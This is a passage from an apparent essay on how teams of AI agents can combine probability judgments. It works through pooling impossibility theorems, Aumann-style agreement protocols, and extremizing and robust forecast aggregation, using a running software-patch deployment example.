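| Fact 1 | Conditionalization, non-dictatorship, event-wise independence | Two or more |
| Fact 2 | Conditionalization, anonymity, neutrality, event-by-event unanimity | Two or more |
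| Fact 3 | Conditionalization, anonymity, event-by-event unanimity | Two, or any larger even number |

Fact 1 follows from older theorems. If every member gives an event probability 0, learning that the event is false changes no member's credences. By conditionalization, it can't change the group's credences either, so the group must also have given the event probability 0. Only weighted averages have both this property and event-wise independence, and a weighted average satisfies conditionalization only if one member has all the weight.

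The proof of Fact 2 starts with two members and three worlds.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Second member | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |
| Group | 5/14 | 5/14 | 2/7 |

Swapping the two members and then swapping worlds 1 and 2 leaves the members' credences unchanged, so anonymity and neutrality require the group to give those two worlds the same probability. Unanimity requires it to give world 3 probability 2/7, so worlds 1 and 2 get 5/14 each.

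Now everyone learns that world 1 is false. The first member gives worlds 2 and 3 probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the second gives them 1/3 and 2/3. By the same symmetry, the group must give each of these worlds 1/2. But conditionalization requires the group to update its earlier probabilities of 5/14 and 4/14 to 5/9 and 4/9, which contradicts this result.

Russell and colleagues extend the proof to larger groups by adding members who hold the average of the first two opinions. This step doesn't work. After world 1 drops out, the added members give the other worlds 5/9 and 4/9, and the symmetry is gone. Fact 2 is still true for groups of any size, though, because its requirements force the group to use the geometric pool, at least when no member has ruled anything out:

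1. The members might learn that one of two particular worlds is the true one. Conditionalization therefore makes the group's ratio between two worlds depend only on the members' ratios between them, and neutrality makes the formula the same for every pair.
2. The ratio of world 1 to world 2, times the ratio of world 2 to world 3, is the ratio of world 1 to world 3. This must hold for the group as well as for each member, so the group's ratio has to be a product of one factor from each member.
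3. By anonymity, every member's factor follows the same formula. If all n members have the ratio r, unanimity requires the group to have it too, so each factor must be the nth root of r.

That is the geometric pool with equal weights. It violates unanimity in the table above because it gives each world a probability of 1/3, although both members gave world 3 a probability of 2/7. Adding members with the average opinion reduces the discrepancy but doesn't remove it.

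Fact 3 drops neutrality, so the formula may favour some worlds over others. Consider two different pairs of opinions about worlds 1, 2 and 3:

- first pair: (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and (1/4, 3/4, 0)
- second pair: (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/2, 0)

The ratios of world 3 to world 1 are 2 and 0 in both pairs. The ratios of world 2 to world 1 are 1 and 3 in the first pair and 3 and 1 in the second. Conditionalization and anonymity therefore require the same group credences for both pairs. Unanimity sets the group credence in world 1 at 1/4 in the first pair and in world 2 at 1/2 in the second. The group ratio of world 2 to world 1 must therefore be 2 when the individual ratios are 1 and 3. The same reasoning applies to any two worlds.

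A third pair of members has probabilities (1/5, 1/5, 3/5) and (1/7, 3/7, 3/7). Their ratios of world 2 to world 1 are 1 and 3, and their ratios of world 3 to world 2 are 3 and 1. The group must use a ratio of 2 in both cases, which makes world 3 four times as likely as world 1. But both members think it is three times as likely, and the group must adopt any ratio its members share. Replacing each member with a bloc of like-minded people extends the result to larger even-sized groups. Russell and colleagues do not settle whether it holds for odd-sized groups.

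They also prove that only weighted geometric pools satisfy conditionalization, neutrality and continuity (small changes in the members' credences never make the group's credences jump). Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups* (2019), adds conditions that their statement needs, such as that at least one world must be possible according to every member. He calls the failure to conditionalize "a death penalty for the averaging rule". He also points out that private information can expose a group to a sure loss if the person offering the bets learns it. That person could even be a member of the group.

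Dietrich's own impossibility result concerns evidence that the list of worlds leaves out. If the worlds are just "safe" and "faulty", a bug report or a test result isn't an event the agents can conditionalize on, although it still changes their credences. He proves that no pooling rule then handles both public evidence, which requires the geometric pool, and private evidence, which requires the multiplicative one. The conflict disappears if the worlds also specify the evidence, as in the earlier eight-world version of the patch example.

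### Fixing the prior or changing the weights

Russell and colleagues describe a simple rule, the fixed-prior rule, that satisfies anonymity and conditionalization. The group chooses a prior at the start and then only removes worlds that its members have ruled out. One version removes a world when every member gives it probability 0, and the other removes it when any member does. The prior could be one member's, an average of everyone's, or an objectively correct prior if there is one. Neutrality would require the prior to be uniform.

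The rule ignores all other differences of opinion. With a uniform prior over "safe" and "faulty", the team would give the patch a 0.5 chance of being safe whether A and B say 0.70 and 0.85 or both say 0.99. If B's credence then rose from 0.99 to 1, the team's probability would jump to 1 under the version that accepts any member's certainty. The rule also violates event-by-event unanimity, as it must for a group of two, by Fact 3.

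On Acme's board, a uniform prior gives the same results as the geometric pool. If the prior is instead the average of the members' initial credences, the board accepts the first bet and refuses the second, because it arrives at a probability of 5/9, the same as if it had pooled before updating. This avoids the loss and keeps the original agreement.

Pettigrew gets the same result by letting the weights change. After each piece of public evidence, a member's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that member had assigned to the evidence. The anvil optimists gave anvils a 1/3 chance of failing and the balloon optimists gave them 2/3, so after anvils fail, equal weights become 1/3 and 2/3. The new average is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9. For the patch, the bug report would shift equal weights to about 0.61 for A and 0.39 for B, and the team would get 0.26 whether it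 updated before or after pooling.

Members who predict the evidence better gain influence, which seems right if the group is unsure whose probabilities to trust. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of two equally expert racegoers who learn that a horse won yesterday. One had thought the win very likely and the other very unlikely, so it is natural to give the first more weight when judging today's race.

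Changing weights doesn't refute the three Facts, because it makes the group's credences depend on more than its members' current ones. After anvils fail, the board gives balloons a 5/9 chance. If anvils had succeeded, it would have given them 4/9. Each member's opinion about balloons would be the same in both cases, so the group has to remember its history.

The board also treats the two factories as dependent, although none of its members do. Elkin and Pettigrew argue that this could expose the board to another sure loss. It could price a $1 ticket on "exactly one succeeds" at 5/9 of a dollar by averaging its members' probabilities for that outcome, or at 1/2 by averaging their probabilities for each factory's success and assuming independence. Anyone could buy the ticket from the board at the lower price and sell it back at the higher one.

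In a 2016 paper, Pettigrew rejects an earlier version of this argument. He imagines a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The tosses are independent given the coin's bias, but one head should raise your credence in a second from 0.5 to 0.82, because it is evidence about the bias. The failure of anvils is likewise evidence about whose judgment the board should trust, so the board has no reason to offer the lower price.

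### No Regrets

Elkin (2021), in *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation*, objects to linear pooling for a different reason. His No Regrets criterion requires that a group never buy a bet for more than the lowest value any member puts on it, or sell one for less than the highest. Suppose one partner in a couple values a used car at $10,000 and the other values it at $6,000. If they compromise and pay $8,000, the second partner regrets the purchase before learning anything new about the car.

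If A and B average their credences, they should be willing to pay or accept $77.50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the patch is safe. A thinks this is $7.50 too much to pay, and B thinks it is $7.50 too little to accept. The geometric pool has the same problem, because any single probability gives one price for both buying and selling, and one price can't satisfy everyone unless they already agree.

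Elkin's alternative is to keep the whole range of the members' credences. The team would then buy the ticket for at most $70 and sell it for at least $85. This rule works well for Acme's board, which accepts the first bet because everyone likes it but refuses the second because half the members dislike it. More generally, if each member updates by Bayes' rule, a group that takes only bets all its members favour can't accept a certain loss, because every member would expect the whole series of bets to make money.

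The drawback of this rule is that it can keep the team from acting. Deploying the patch is like buying the ticket for $80, so the team would wait. It would also wait if nine agents were almost certain that the patch was safe and a tenth gave it 0.75. Elkin replies that a group regrets a missed bet only after learning the outcome, but this isn't convincing for a team that has to choose between deploying and waiting, because B can work out in advance that waiting gives up an expected gain of 0.25. The rule in effect gives the most cautious agent a veto, which makes sense only if a wrong action is much worse than a missed opportunity and the payoffs don't already reflect that.

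### Agents that make many linked decisions

A team that decides about only one patch has little reason to worry about Acme's loss. It makes no second bet, and the order of pooling and updating changed its probability by only about 0.02 after the bug report. If the agents' agreement seems well founded, the team can reasonably preserve it and average their probabilities.

This excuse is weaker for agents that test, deploy and roll back software every day. They can lose money even if nobody is trying to exploit them. Acme would lose the same 1 thousand if the first bet were an ordinary investment and the second an insurance policy from someone else. Elkin and Pettigrew also give a reason for consistency that doesn't involve bets. If a company is liable for an injury whenever its credence that a product would cause harm was above some threshold, the verdict shouldn't depend on whether the court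 pools the directors' credences before or after updating them.

For such agents, pooling once and then updating the group's own credences looks better than averaging again each time. Software agents can easily keep the record this requires. Before each test, every agent states how likely the test is to pass, and the team adjusts the weights when the result arrives. This works only for evidence the whole team sees. If A runs a test privately and reports only its new credence, the team can't tell how to change the weights, so A should report the result as well. When agents can't keep a history or share results, the geometric pool is the safer choice for linked decisions, provided they fix a detailed list of worlds at the start and accept that the team's probability will sometimes differ from one they all share.

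## Exchanging evidence or beliefs until the agents agree

Agents that can exchange several messages don't need a pooling formula, because they can keep announcing and revising their credences until they agree.

For the patch, this takes two messages if A and B share a prior of 0.5 and know how accurate each other's tests are. A announces 0.70. It would have announced 0.30 if its test had failed, so B can tell that A's test passed. B combines the two results and announces 0.93. B would have announced 0.29 if its own test had failed, so A now knows that both tests passed and also moves to 0.93. The agents agree because each used the other's number to work out what the other had seen, not because they compromised.

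### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two agents have a common prior and their credences in an event are common knowledge, those credences must be equal, even if the agents have seen completely different evidence. Something is common knowledge if both agents know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

The proof starts with the smallest set of worlds that the agents commonly know to contain the true one. A's possible evidence divides this set into pieces. A must have the same credence in the event, a, in every piece, since otherwise A's credence wouldn't be common knowledge. Because the event has probability a in each piece, it has probability a in the whole set. By the same argument, its probability in the whole set is also B's credence, b. The agents share a prior, which gives the event only one probability in the set, so a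 equals b.

Two agents can know each other's credences and still disagree. Aumann's example has four equally likely worlds. Suppose they are four possible builds of the patch, and only the first and fourth are safe. A learns whether the build is one of the first two or one of the last two. B learns only whether it is the fourth. If it is the first, A's credence that the build is safe is 1/2 and B's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But B can't rule out the third build, and if it were the third, A wouldn't know whether B's credence was 1/3 or 1.

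The agents can remove the doubt by announcing their probabilities in turn. A says 1/2. B says 1/3, so A rules out the fourth build. A then says 1/2 again. A would have switched to 0 if the build were the third, so B rules out the third build and moves to 1/2.

Real agents are rarely certain about each other's credences. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, describe an extension by Monderer, Samet and Neeman that needs only common belief to degree p. This means that every agent assigns a probability of at least p to the agents having the stated credences, at least p to every agent doing so, and so on. The credences can then differ by at most 1 − p. A and B could stay at 0.70 and 0.85 only if p were 0.85 or less.

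### Taking turns

In 1982, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that if there are finitely many worlds, agents with a common prior who take turns announcing their credences eventually agree. Announcements can rule out worlds only finitely many times. Once they stop doing so, the credences are common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

Agents can easily stop too early. This example uses a construction from *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023). The patch is one of 34 equally likely patches. A's check sorts them into two groups, and B's check sorts them into three.

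| | B sees X | B sees Y | B sees Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sees 1 | 9 safe, 1 faulty | none | 8 faulty |
| A sees 2 | 8 faulty | 8 safe | none |

Suppose A sees 1 and B sees X. Half the patches in each row are safe, so A says 0.5, as it would in either row. Half the patches in column X are safe, so B also says 0.5. B would have said 1 in column Y and 0 in column Z, so A can now tell that the patch is one of the ten in the top left cell, and says 0.9. A would have said 0 in the second row, so B can tell that the patch is in the first and moves to 0.9 too. A team that stopped when both agents said 0.5 would wait, although its combined evidence favours deploying.

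Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a longer case in which both agents say 1/4 in the first four announcements and then jump to 3/4. They also prove that any finite sequence of credences could come from two perfectly rational agents, as long as neither agent contradicts a credence of exactly 0 or 1. Someone monitoring a pair of AI agents therefore can't tell from their credences alone whether they are reasoning properly, and would also need to know what evidence the agents had seen.

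The agents can test the theorem's assumptions themselves. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) uses a result by Hanson, which implies that an agent that has just announced its credence should expect the listener's new credence to equal its own on average. After announcing 0.70, A expects B to reply 0.93 with probability 0.64 and 0.29 with probability 0.36, which averages to 0.70. If A can predict that B's replies will average less than the credence A announced, at least one of the assumptions has failed.

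### Agreement without accuracy

Agents can agree at once and still fail to find the answer, as with Chu and Shen's connectors. This also happens if two agents each privately see a different toss of a fair coin and want to know whether the tosses match. Each gives a probability of 1/2 whatever it sees, so exchanging probabilities tells them nothing, although their two observations together determine the answer. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) uses an equivalent problem to show that Aumann's theorem doesn't guarantee a good answer.

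Such cases are rare for perfect Bayesians, because different observations must produce exactly the same credence. A LessWrong review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever* replaces the coins with two slightly uneven dice whose faces have probabilities from 16.4% to 17.0%. Each roll gives an agent a slightly different credence in a match, so announcing the credence reveals the roll. But an agent that rounds to the nearest percent would announce only 16% or 17%, losing most of the information.

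Agents can also reach agreement after sharing only part of their information. In another example from the review, a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Two agents each see one of two tosses, chosen at random, and neither knows which toss the other saw. Both see heads, and each reports a 90% probability that the coin favours heads. They then agree on 94%, because they may have seen the same toss. If they had also said which toss they saw, they would have agreed on 90% if it was the same toss and 99% if it was not.

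Frongillo and colleagues looked for a condition that makes agreement accurate, and proposed that the agents' evidence be informational substitutes. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if each is less valuable to someone who already has the other. The value of a piece of evidence is how much it reduces the expected squared error. A's matching coin does not reduce the error on its own, but it reduces it from 0.25 to 0 for someone who has seen B's coin, so the coins are not substitutes. The patch tests are, because A's test reduces the error by 0.04 on its own and by only about 0.01 after B's.

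The full condition, called rectangle substitutes, requires this pattern to hold at every point in any conversation, as the agents narrow down what each other saw. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, under this condition, agents who nearly agree are also close to the credence that all their evidence supports. They measure agreement as an average over everything the agents might have seen, so credences that happen to match on one occasion don't count as agreement. If the average squared gap between the agents' credences is at most 4ε, each agent's average squared distance from the credence supported by all the evidence is at most 10ε^(1/3).

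The proof divides the scale from 0 to 1 into short intervals:

1. If the agents nearly agree, their credences usually fall in the same interval, so B would learn little from hearing which interval A's credence is in.
2. The rest of A's evidence can move A's credence only within that interval.
3. Because the evidence is substitutable, that remainder would change B's credence no more than it changes A's, on average. B must therefore already be close to the full-evidence credence.

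The bound is loose. The average squared distance can never exceed 0.25, so the theorem is informative only when the typical gap between the agents is below about 0.008. If the evidence violates the condition by at most δ on average, the bound rises by only δ.

AI teams that split up a codebase may often violate the condition badly. One agent might see that a function returns metres, while another sees that the code calling it expects feet. Neither fact is alarming alone, so both agents could confidently agree that the patch is safe.

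### How long agreement takes

Aaronson proved that two agents with a common prior need at most 1/(δε²) messages to bring their credences within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For a gap of 0.1 and a probability of 90%, the limit is 1,000 messages. This limit does not depend on how much evidence the agents have.

The proof uses the average of an agent's squared credence over everything the agents might have seen. This average is higher for better-informed agents. A listener knows everything the speaker's credence conveys, so after updating, its average exceeds the speaker's by the average squared gap between their two credences. As long as the agents differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message therefore raises the average by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, so the agents must reach the required agreement within 1/(δε²) messages.

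Instead of sending exact numbers, each agent can say whether its credence is higher than, lower than or close to that of an observer who has heard only the conversation. Each message then takes two bits, and the number of messages still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²). For N agents in a network, it grows in proportion to Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of links separating any two agents.

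These are worst cases, and A and B needed only two messages. But Aaronson also constructs a problem in which announcing credences takes almost 1/ε² messages and a different protocol takes two. Computation is a bigger obstacle than the number of messages. His procedure for imitating perfect Bayesians, which he calls impractical, takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that expression equals a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1.

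*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) obtains the same 1/(δε²) bound without requiring perfect Bayesians or a common prior. The agents predict a new case each day and then see the outcome. Their predictions must satisfy conversation calibration, which means that an agent's predictions are right on average among the cases where it made the same prediction after hearing the same number from the other agent. If B often answers A's 0.70 with 0.93, then 93% of the patches in those cases should be safe. Over enough days, the agents come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of the days, and their final predictions have a lower squared error than either agent's first ones.

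Collina and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that turns any predictive model into a conversation-calibrated one. With more than two agents, it is enough for one agent to be calibrated with each of the others, and each of them with it.

If the agents announce only the actions they prefer, the bound falls to 1/(δε). They count as agreeing when each expects to lose at most ε in utility by taking the other's action, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. A expects to lose 0.1 by deploying, and B expects to lose 0.05 by waiting, so with ε at 0.1 they count as agreeing from the start. To settle their dispute, the team would need a smaller ε. With ε at 0.02 and δ at 0.1, the limit is 500 rounds.

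Calibrated agents can still miss the answer. For example, two agents that always give a probability of 1/2 that two coins match are conversation-calibrated but never learn anything. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) gives conditions weaker than substitutes under which agreement combines the agents' information. It also proves that, for any prior, Bayesian agreement is at least as accurate as the best linear function of both agents' data. In the coin example that function is the constant 1/2, so the result guarantees no more accuracy than always answering 1/2.

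*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that agents who announce their preferred actions until they agree may need arbitrarily many bits, even for problems they could solve directly with only a few. The utility they can get by agreeing also falls exponentially as the number of bits needed for a direct solution rises. The paper offers an alternative protocol that works under weaker assumptions than either substitutes or the 2025 conditions.

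### Combining what the credences rest on

A single credence also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Aumann considers two people who start with a uniform prior over a coin's rate of heads. One head in one toss gives a credence of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads, and so do three heads in four tosses. If neither person knows how many tosses the other saw, they can't work out from the other's credence of 2/3 how much to change their own.

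Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, recommend combining the evidence first and deriving the group's credence from the total. Suppose Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses and Beatrice 3 in 10, so both estimate the chance of heads at 0.3. Any average of their estimates is also 0.3, but it doesn't determine how much the group should change its estimate after new tosses. If the next ten tosses are all heads, Beatrice's estimate would rise to 13/20, or 0.65, and Ahmed's to 40/110, or 0.36. If the tosses they first saw were different, their combined evidence was 33 heads in 110, so the group's estimate should rise to 43/120, which is also 0.36.

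Babic and colleagues call this resistance to new evidence resilience. They treat a prior as a number of imaginary observations. An agent whose prior is worth one white and one blue ball raises its probability of drawing white from 0.5 to 0.58 after seeing 6 white balls in 10 draws, while an agent whose prior is worth ten of each raises it only to 0.53.

The method also removes double counting. Suppose A has seen 20 similar patches, of which 14 were safe, and B has seen 20, of which 17 were safe. Adding these up gives 31 out of 40, or 0.775, and the team waits. But if five patches appear in both logs, and three of those were faulty, the agents have seen 35 distinct patches, of which 29 were safe. That gives 0.83, so the team should deploy.

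Software agents are well placed to exchange evidence without counting it twice, because test runs and patches usually have identifiers that reveal duplicates. Exchanging evidence is harder when an agent can't break its judgment down into observations. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that when a forecaster has only two analysts' predictions and doesn't know what they are based on, their approach can't supply a formula for combining them and can only help judge which combinations are reasonable.

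### Whether AI agents meet the assumptions

Agents can have the common prior that Aumann's theorem requires without sharing a whole picture of the world. *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (Cepollaro and Di Biagio, 2026) proves the theorem for agents that agree only on the probability of each combination of what A observes, what B observes and how the event turns out. A and B therefore need only the same prior for the patch and the same view of how each test behaves on safe and faulty patches.

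Copies of one model probably come closest. Given the same instructions and context, they assign the same probabilities, apart from any randomness in how they produce their answers. If they then read different files, most of the difference between their probabilities should come from the files. But different instructions could also change what they report. A copy told to look for faults may report a lower probability that the patch is safe, even though the instruction isn't evidence about the patch.

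Models from different developers have different training data and methods, so there is less reason to expect a common prior. Aumann cites John Harsanyi's view that differences in probability should come only from differences in information, and Aaronson similarly asks what could have made two people's priors differ. For language models, much of the difference comes from training data. Treating that data as private evidence added to a common prior doesn't help the models much, because neither can list for the other everything that shaped its credences. Before showing the models any private evidence, a team can at least check whether their priors differ by asking each one how likely the patch is to be safe and how likely safe and faulty patches are to pass each test.

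Sharing a prior isn't sufficient either. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem doesn't state. Two of them are that the agents have common knowledge of which prior they share, and that they have common knowledge that each updates by conditionalization. Two copies of a model that don't know they are copies would fail the first. Even if every condition holds, the shared prior may be wrong. Aaronson's bounds apply to what the agents expect under their own prior, so copies with the same blind spot could quickly agree on a mistake.

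In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well language models update. They gave models short statements as evidence, such as a preference for reading social observers, and measured how the odds shifted between, for example, Jane Austen and Shakespeare as the speaker's favourite author. They then compared each shift with the one Bayes' rule required, given the likelihoods the model itself assigned. Across the ten models they tabulate, the correlation between actual and required shifts ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and generally rose with model size. But every model moved too little, with a slope between 0.30 and 0.48 relating actual to required shifts in log-odds.

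Under-reaction of this size could change the team's decision. Full updating on both patch tests adds 2.58 to the log-odds. With only 48% of that update, the team would reach a probability of 0.78 and wait, instead of reaching 0.93 and deploying. However, Imran and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, so the figures may not apply to today's leading agents. The method may also explain some of the shortfall, since the slope was lower when the evidence was a phrase to which the model assigned a low probability.

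Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied larger, instruction-tuned models in games with hidden information, such as a simplified form of poker. They trained linear classifiers to predict the hidden facts from a model's internal activity, then compared these predictions with the model's own answers about those facts. The classifiers' predictions were more accurate in four of five tasks. The probability a model announces may therefore leave out information computed inside the model, which is a problem for any method that relies on announcements.

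The models also gave too much weight to the first and most recent observations, and their updates drifted further from Bayes' rule as the games went on. Agents exchanging hundreds of credences could drift in the same way. A and B can avoid this by telling each other, in two short messages, that their tests passed.

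## Pooling when nobody knows how far the evidence overlaps

When A and B can't tell each other what they have seen, the team has only 0.70 and 0.85 to work with. If it knew how much of the evidence behind those numbers was the same, it could add the agents' log-odds and subtract the part that both had counted:

group log-odds = A's log-odds + B's log-odds − log-odds of what they share

The last term includes the prior, because both agents started from it. With a prior of 0.5, which has log-odds of 0, A's log-odds are 0.85 and B's are 1.73. Suppose both agents read the same code review, which contributed 0.6 to each total, enough by itself to raise a credence from 0.5 to 0.65. The group log-odds are then 0.85 + 1.73 − 0.6 = 1.98, and the group credence is 0.88.

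*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) gives the same formula for agents who have independent evidence and share only the prior. If they also share evidence, their private evidence must be independent given both the patch's true state and the shared evidence. Two tests run on the same unreliable server would not meet this condition.

The group credence is 0.93 if none of A's evidence is shared and 0.85 if all of it is, so the team should deploy in either case or anywhere in between. The linear pool (0.775) and the geometric pool (0.784) are both below this range. The team should wait only if the shared part exceeds about 1.20, which would mean that A's private evidence counted against the patch.

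A bad guess about the overlap causes a larger error in a larger team, because the formula subtracts the shared part once for every agent after the first. Suppose ten agents start at 0.5 and each reports 0.70. The group credence is 0.96 if the shared evidence adds 0.6 to each agent's natural log-odds, but 0.78 if it adds 0.8.

### Why averages are too timid

An average of well-informed credences is usually too cautious. Forecasters often correct it by extremizing, which means pushing it towards 0 or 1. Baron and colleagues argue for this in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014).

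Averaging probabilities can pull the result toward 0.5, partly because the probability scale is compressed at its ends. Suppose the evidence supports 0.95, and three agents make errors of −1.5, 0 and +1.5 in log-odds. They report 0.81, 0.95 and 0.99, which average 0.92. The errors cancel in log-odds, but the average probability is too low because a report can fall further below 0.95 than it can rise above it. The median is still 0.95, and averaging the log-odds arguably avoids the problem too.

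The other reason is that each agent allows for the evidence it hasn't seen. An agent that has seen a tenth of the evidence should stay fairly close to the prior, but a team that has seen all of it shouldn't. If ten agents start at 0.5 and each reaches 0.6 on independent evidence, the group credence should be 0.98. The mean, the median and the average log-odds all give 0.6, so comparing the mean with the median can in principle help to separate the two effects.

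The overlap formula shows how much to extremize for the second reason. With n agents and a prior of 0.5, let s be the shared part as a fraction of the agents' average log-odds. Then

group log-odds = a × average log-odds, where a = n − (n − 1)s.

If the agents share no evidence, a equals n, and the team adds their evidence together. If they share all their evidence, a equals 1, which gives the geometric pool. For A and B, a shared part of 0.6 is 46% of their average log-odds of 1.29, so a is about 1.54 and the pooled probability is again 0.88.

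Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, also multiply the average log-odds by a single number, which they fit to data. They argue that having only one parameter protects against overfitting. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, cautions that even one parameter gives the forecaster some freedom to choose the answer. That freedom matters for the patch, where any value of *a* above 1.07 changes the decision from waiting to deploying.

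### Why better weights don't help

Satopää proves in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* that when the agents are calibrated and sometimes disagree, no fixed weights are good enough for the team to avoid extremizing, unless one agent gets all the weight.

The average of two calibrated probabilities can be uncalibrated. In the earlier example of 100 patches, A always said 0.70 and B said either 0.85 or 0.55. Both agents were calibrated, but their average was 0.775 for patches that were safe 85% of the time and 0.625 for patches that were safe 55% of the time.

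A short argument covers most cases. Suppose some average always equalled the credence that all the reports together support.

1. Take the highest credence, h, that any agent ever reports while another agent disagrees. Consider every case in which that agent reports h.
2. If the others agree with it, the average is h. If they don't, the average is below h, because nobody reports more than h in a disagreement.
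3. Over all these cases, then, the average has a mean below h.
4. But the agent is calibrated, so the claim is true in a proportion h of these cases. A rule that used all the information would have a mean of exactly h, which is a contradiction.

The argument also covers medians and trimmed means, provided they stay strictly between the highest and lowest credences whenever the agents disagree. It assumes that the agents can report only finitely many different credences, so that a highest one exists. Satopää's result for fixed weights holds without this assumption.

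A pooling rule can stay within the range of the agents' probabilities if it sometimes returns the lowest or highest of them. Satopää imagines two forecasters estimating the probability that a die shows an even number. One learns whether it shows 1, and the other learns whether it shows 6. If it shows neither, they report 0.6 and 0.4, and the right answer is 0.5. If it shows 1, they report 0 and 0.4, and the right answer is 0.

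The theorem also holds in the case where A and B had each watched 100 patches and averaging worked, since the average was slightly too close to 0.5. With a uniform prior over the rate of safe patches, A and B would report 0.696 and 0.843, which average 0.770. An agent that had watched all 200 patches would report 0.772. The difference is tiny because each agent's 100 observations far outweigh the prior.

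### When extremizing is wrong

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) point out in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that averaging two credences counts the prior twice. The average is therefore too close to the prior, which need not be 0.5. If it rains in Phoenix on 10% of days, a 40% forecast is further from the prior than a 30% one, although it is closer to 0.5. Similarly, the 0.625 in the example of 100 patches should move down to 0.55, away from the base rate of 0.70, and moving it up, away from 0.5, would make it worse.

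This mistake could be costly for the team. If A and B started at 0.9, both found reasons to doubt the patch, and the right credence is 0.60. Doubling their average log-odds would instead give 0.93, and the team would deploy. The remedy is to measure the log-odds from the prior:

group log-odds = prior log-odds + a × (average log-odds − prior log-odds)

Shared evidence reduces the need to extremize and can even reverse it. In an example from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two analysts start with a uniform prior over the loan default rate, and each sees two loans. One sees two defaults and gives the next loan a 0.75 chance of defaulting. If the other sees one default and one repayment, she gives it a 0.5 chance. The average of their probabilities is 0.625.

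If the analysts saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and the right answer is 4/6, or 0.67. But if they had one loan in common, it must have defaulted, because the first analyst saw only defaults. Together they then saw three loans and two defaults, so the right answer is 3/5, or 0.60, and the average is too extreme. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, the published version of the paper, reports that its method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set.

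Extremizing is also a mistake if the agents' probabilities differ only because of noise. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) contrast forecasters who use different information with forecasters who try to measure the same true probability but make random errors. They consider the second explanation implausible for people, since everyone would have to apply the same procedure to the same data and make many small mistakes.

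It seems to fit one language model that answers the same prompt ten times, though. If the median answer is 0.75, the team has learned roughly what the model's estimate is, and more samples add no evidence about the patch. Doubling the log-odds would give 0.90 and lead the team to deploy. In Satopää's similar example of a good average, 787 people at a country fair in Plymouth in 1906 looked at the same ox and guessed its weight. Their average was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

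In most groups, members differ in both their information and their errors. Satopää warns that a method that treats every difference as information will overfit to the errors. A team with past forecasts and outcomes can use them to estimate how much to extremize, and extremizing often yields gains on such records. A team without these records has to choose a rule that does tolerably well however much the evidence overlaps.

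### Minimizing the worst-case loss

Robust aggregation means choosing the rule whose worst result is least bad. Arieli and colleagues assume that the agents share a prior and update correctly, but that whoever combines their credences knows neither the prior nor how the evidence arose. They compare each rule with an observer who knows both and has seen all the evidence. A rule's regret is the average squared distance, in the worst possible case, between its credence and the observer's. This is also how much worse the rule's expected Brier score is than the observer's.

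| What the team knows about two agents | Lowest regret a rule can guarantee | A rule that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | Always answer 0.5 |
| One has seen everything the other has, but the team doesn't know which | 0.0225 | Give more weight to credences near 0 or 1 |
| Their evidence is independent given the truth | Between 0.0225 and 0.0250 | Guess a prior close to the average credence (0.0250) |

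The first row reflects problems like the two matching coins. In the other rows, a regret of 0.0225 corresponds to a typical error of 0.15. Simple averaging has a regret of 0.0625 in the second row, which it reaches when one agent knows nothing and the other knows the answer. Following whichever credence is more extreme does worse, with a regret of at least 0.0714.

The best rule for the second row weights each credence p in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), or to the square root of that if the credences differ by more than 0.4. For independent evidence, Arieli and colleagues suggest using the average credence as the prior in the overlap formula. This rule has a regret of 0.0260, and a small adjustment to the guessed prior lowers it to 0.0250.

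These two rules are algebraically identical when the credences are within 0.4 of each other. For the patch, both give 0.793, and the team narrowly falls short of deploying. Using the average as the prior always gives an answer between the two credences, so a team that protects itself this way loses the benefit of extremizing. If the team knows its prior, it should use that instead.

Not knowing the prior does more harm when there are more agents. Suppose 100 agents have independent evidence about the patch, and 75 give a probability of 0.75 that it is safe while 25 give 0.25. If the prior was 0.5, the patch is almost certainly safe. If the prior was 0.7, it is almost certainly faulty, because the evidence raised most agents' probabilities only slightly and lowered the others' a lot. Arieli and colleagues construct a series of such cases to prove that the lowest possible regret approaches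 0.25 as the number of agents grows. A large team that knows nothing about the prior can therefore guarantee only slightly better results than it would get by always answering 0.5.

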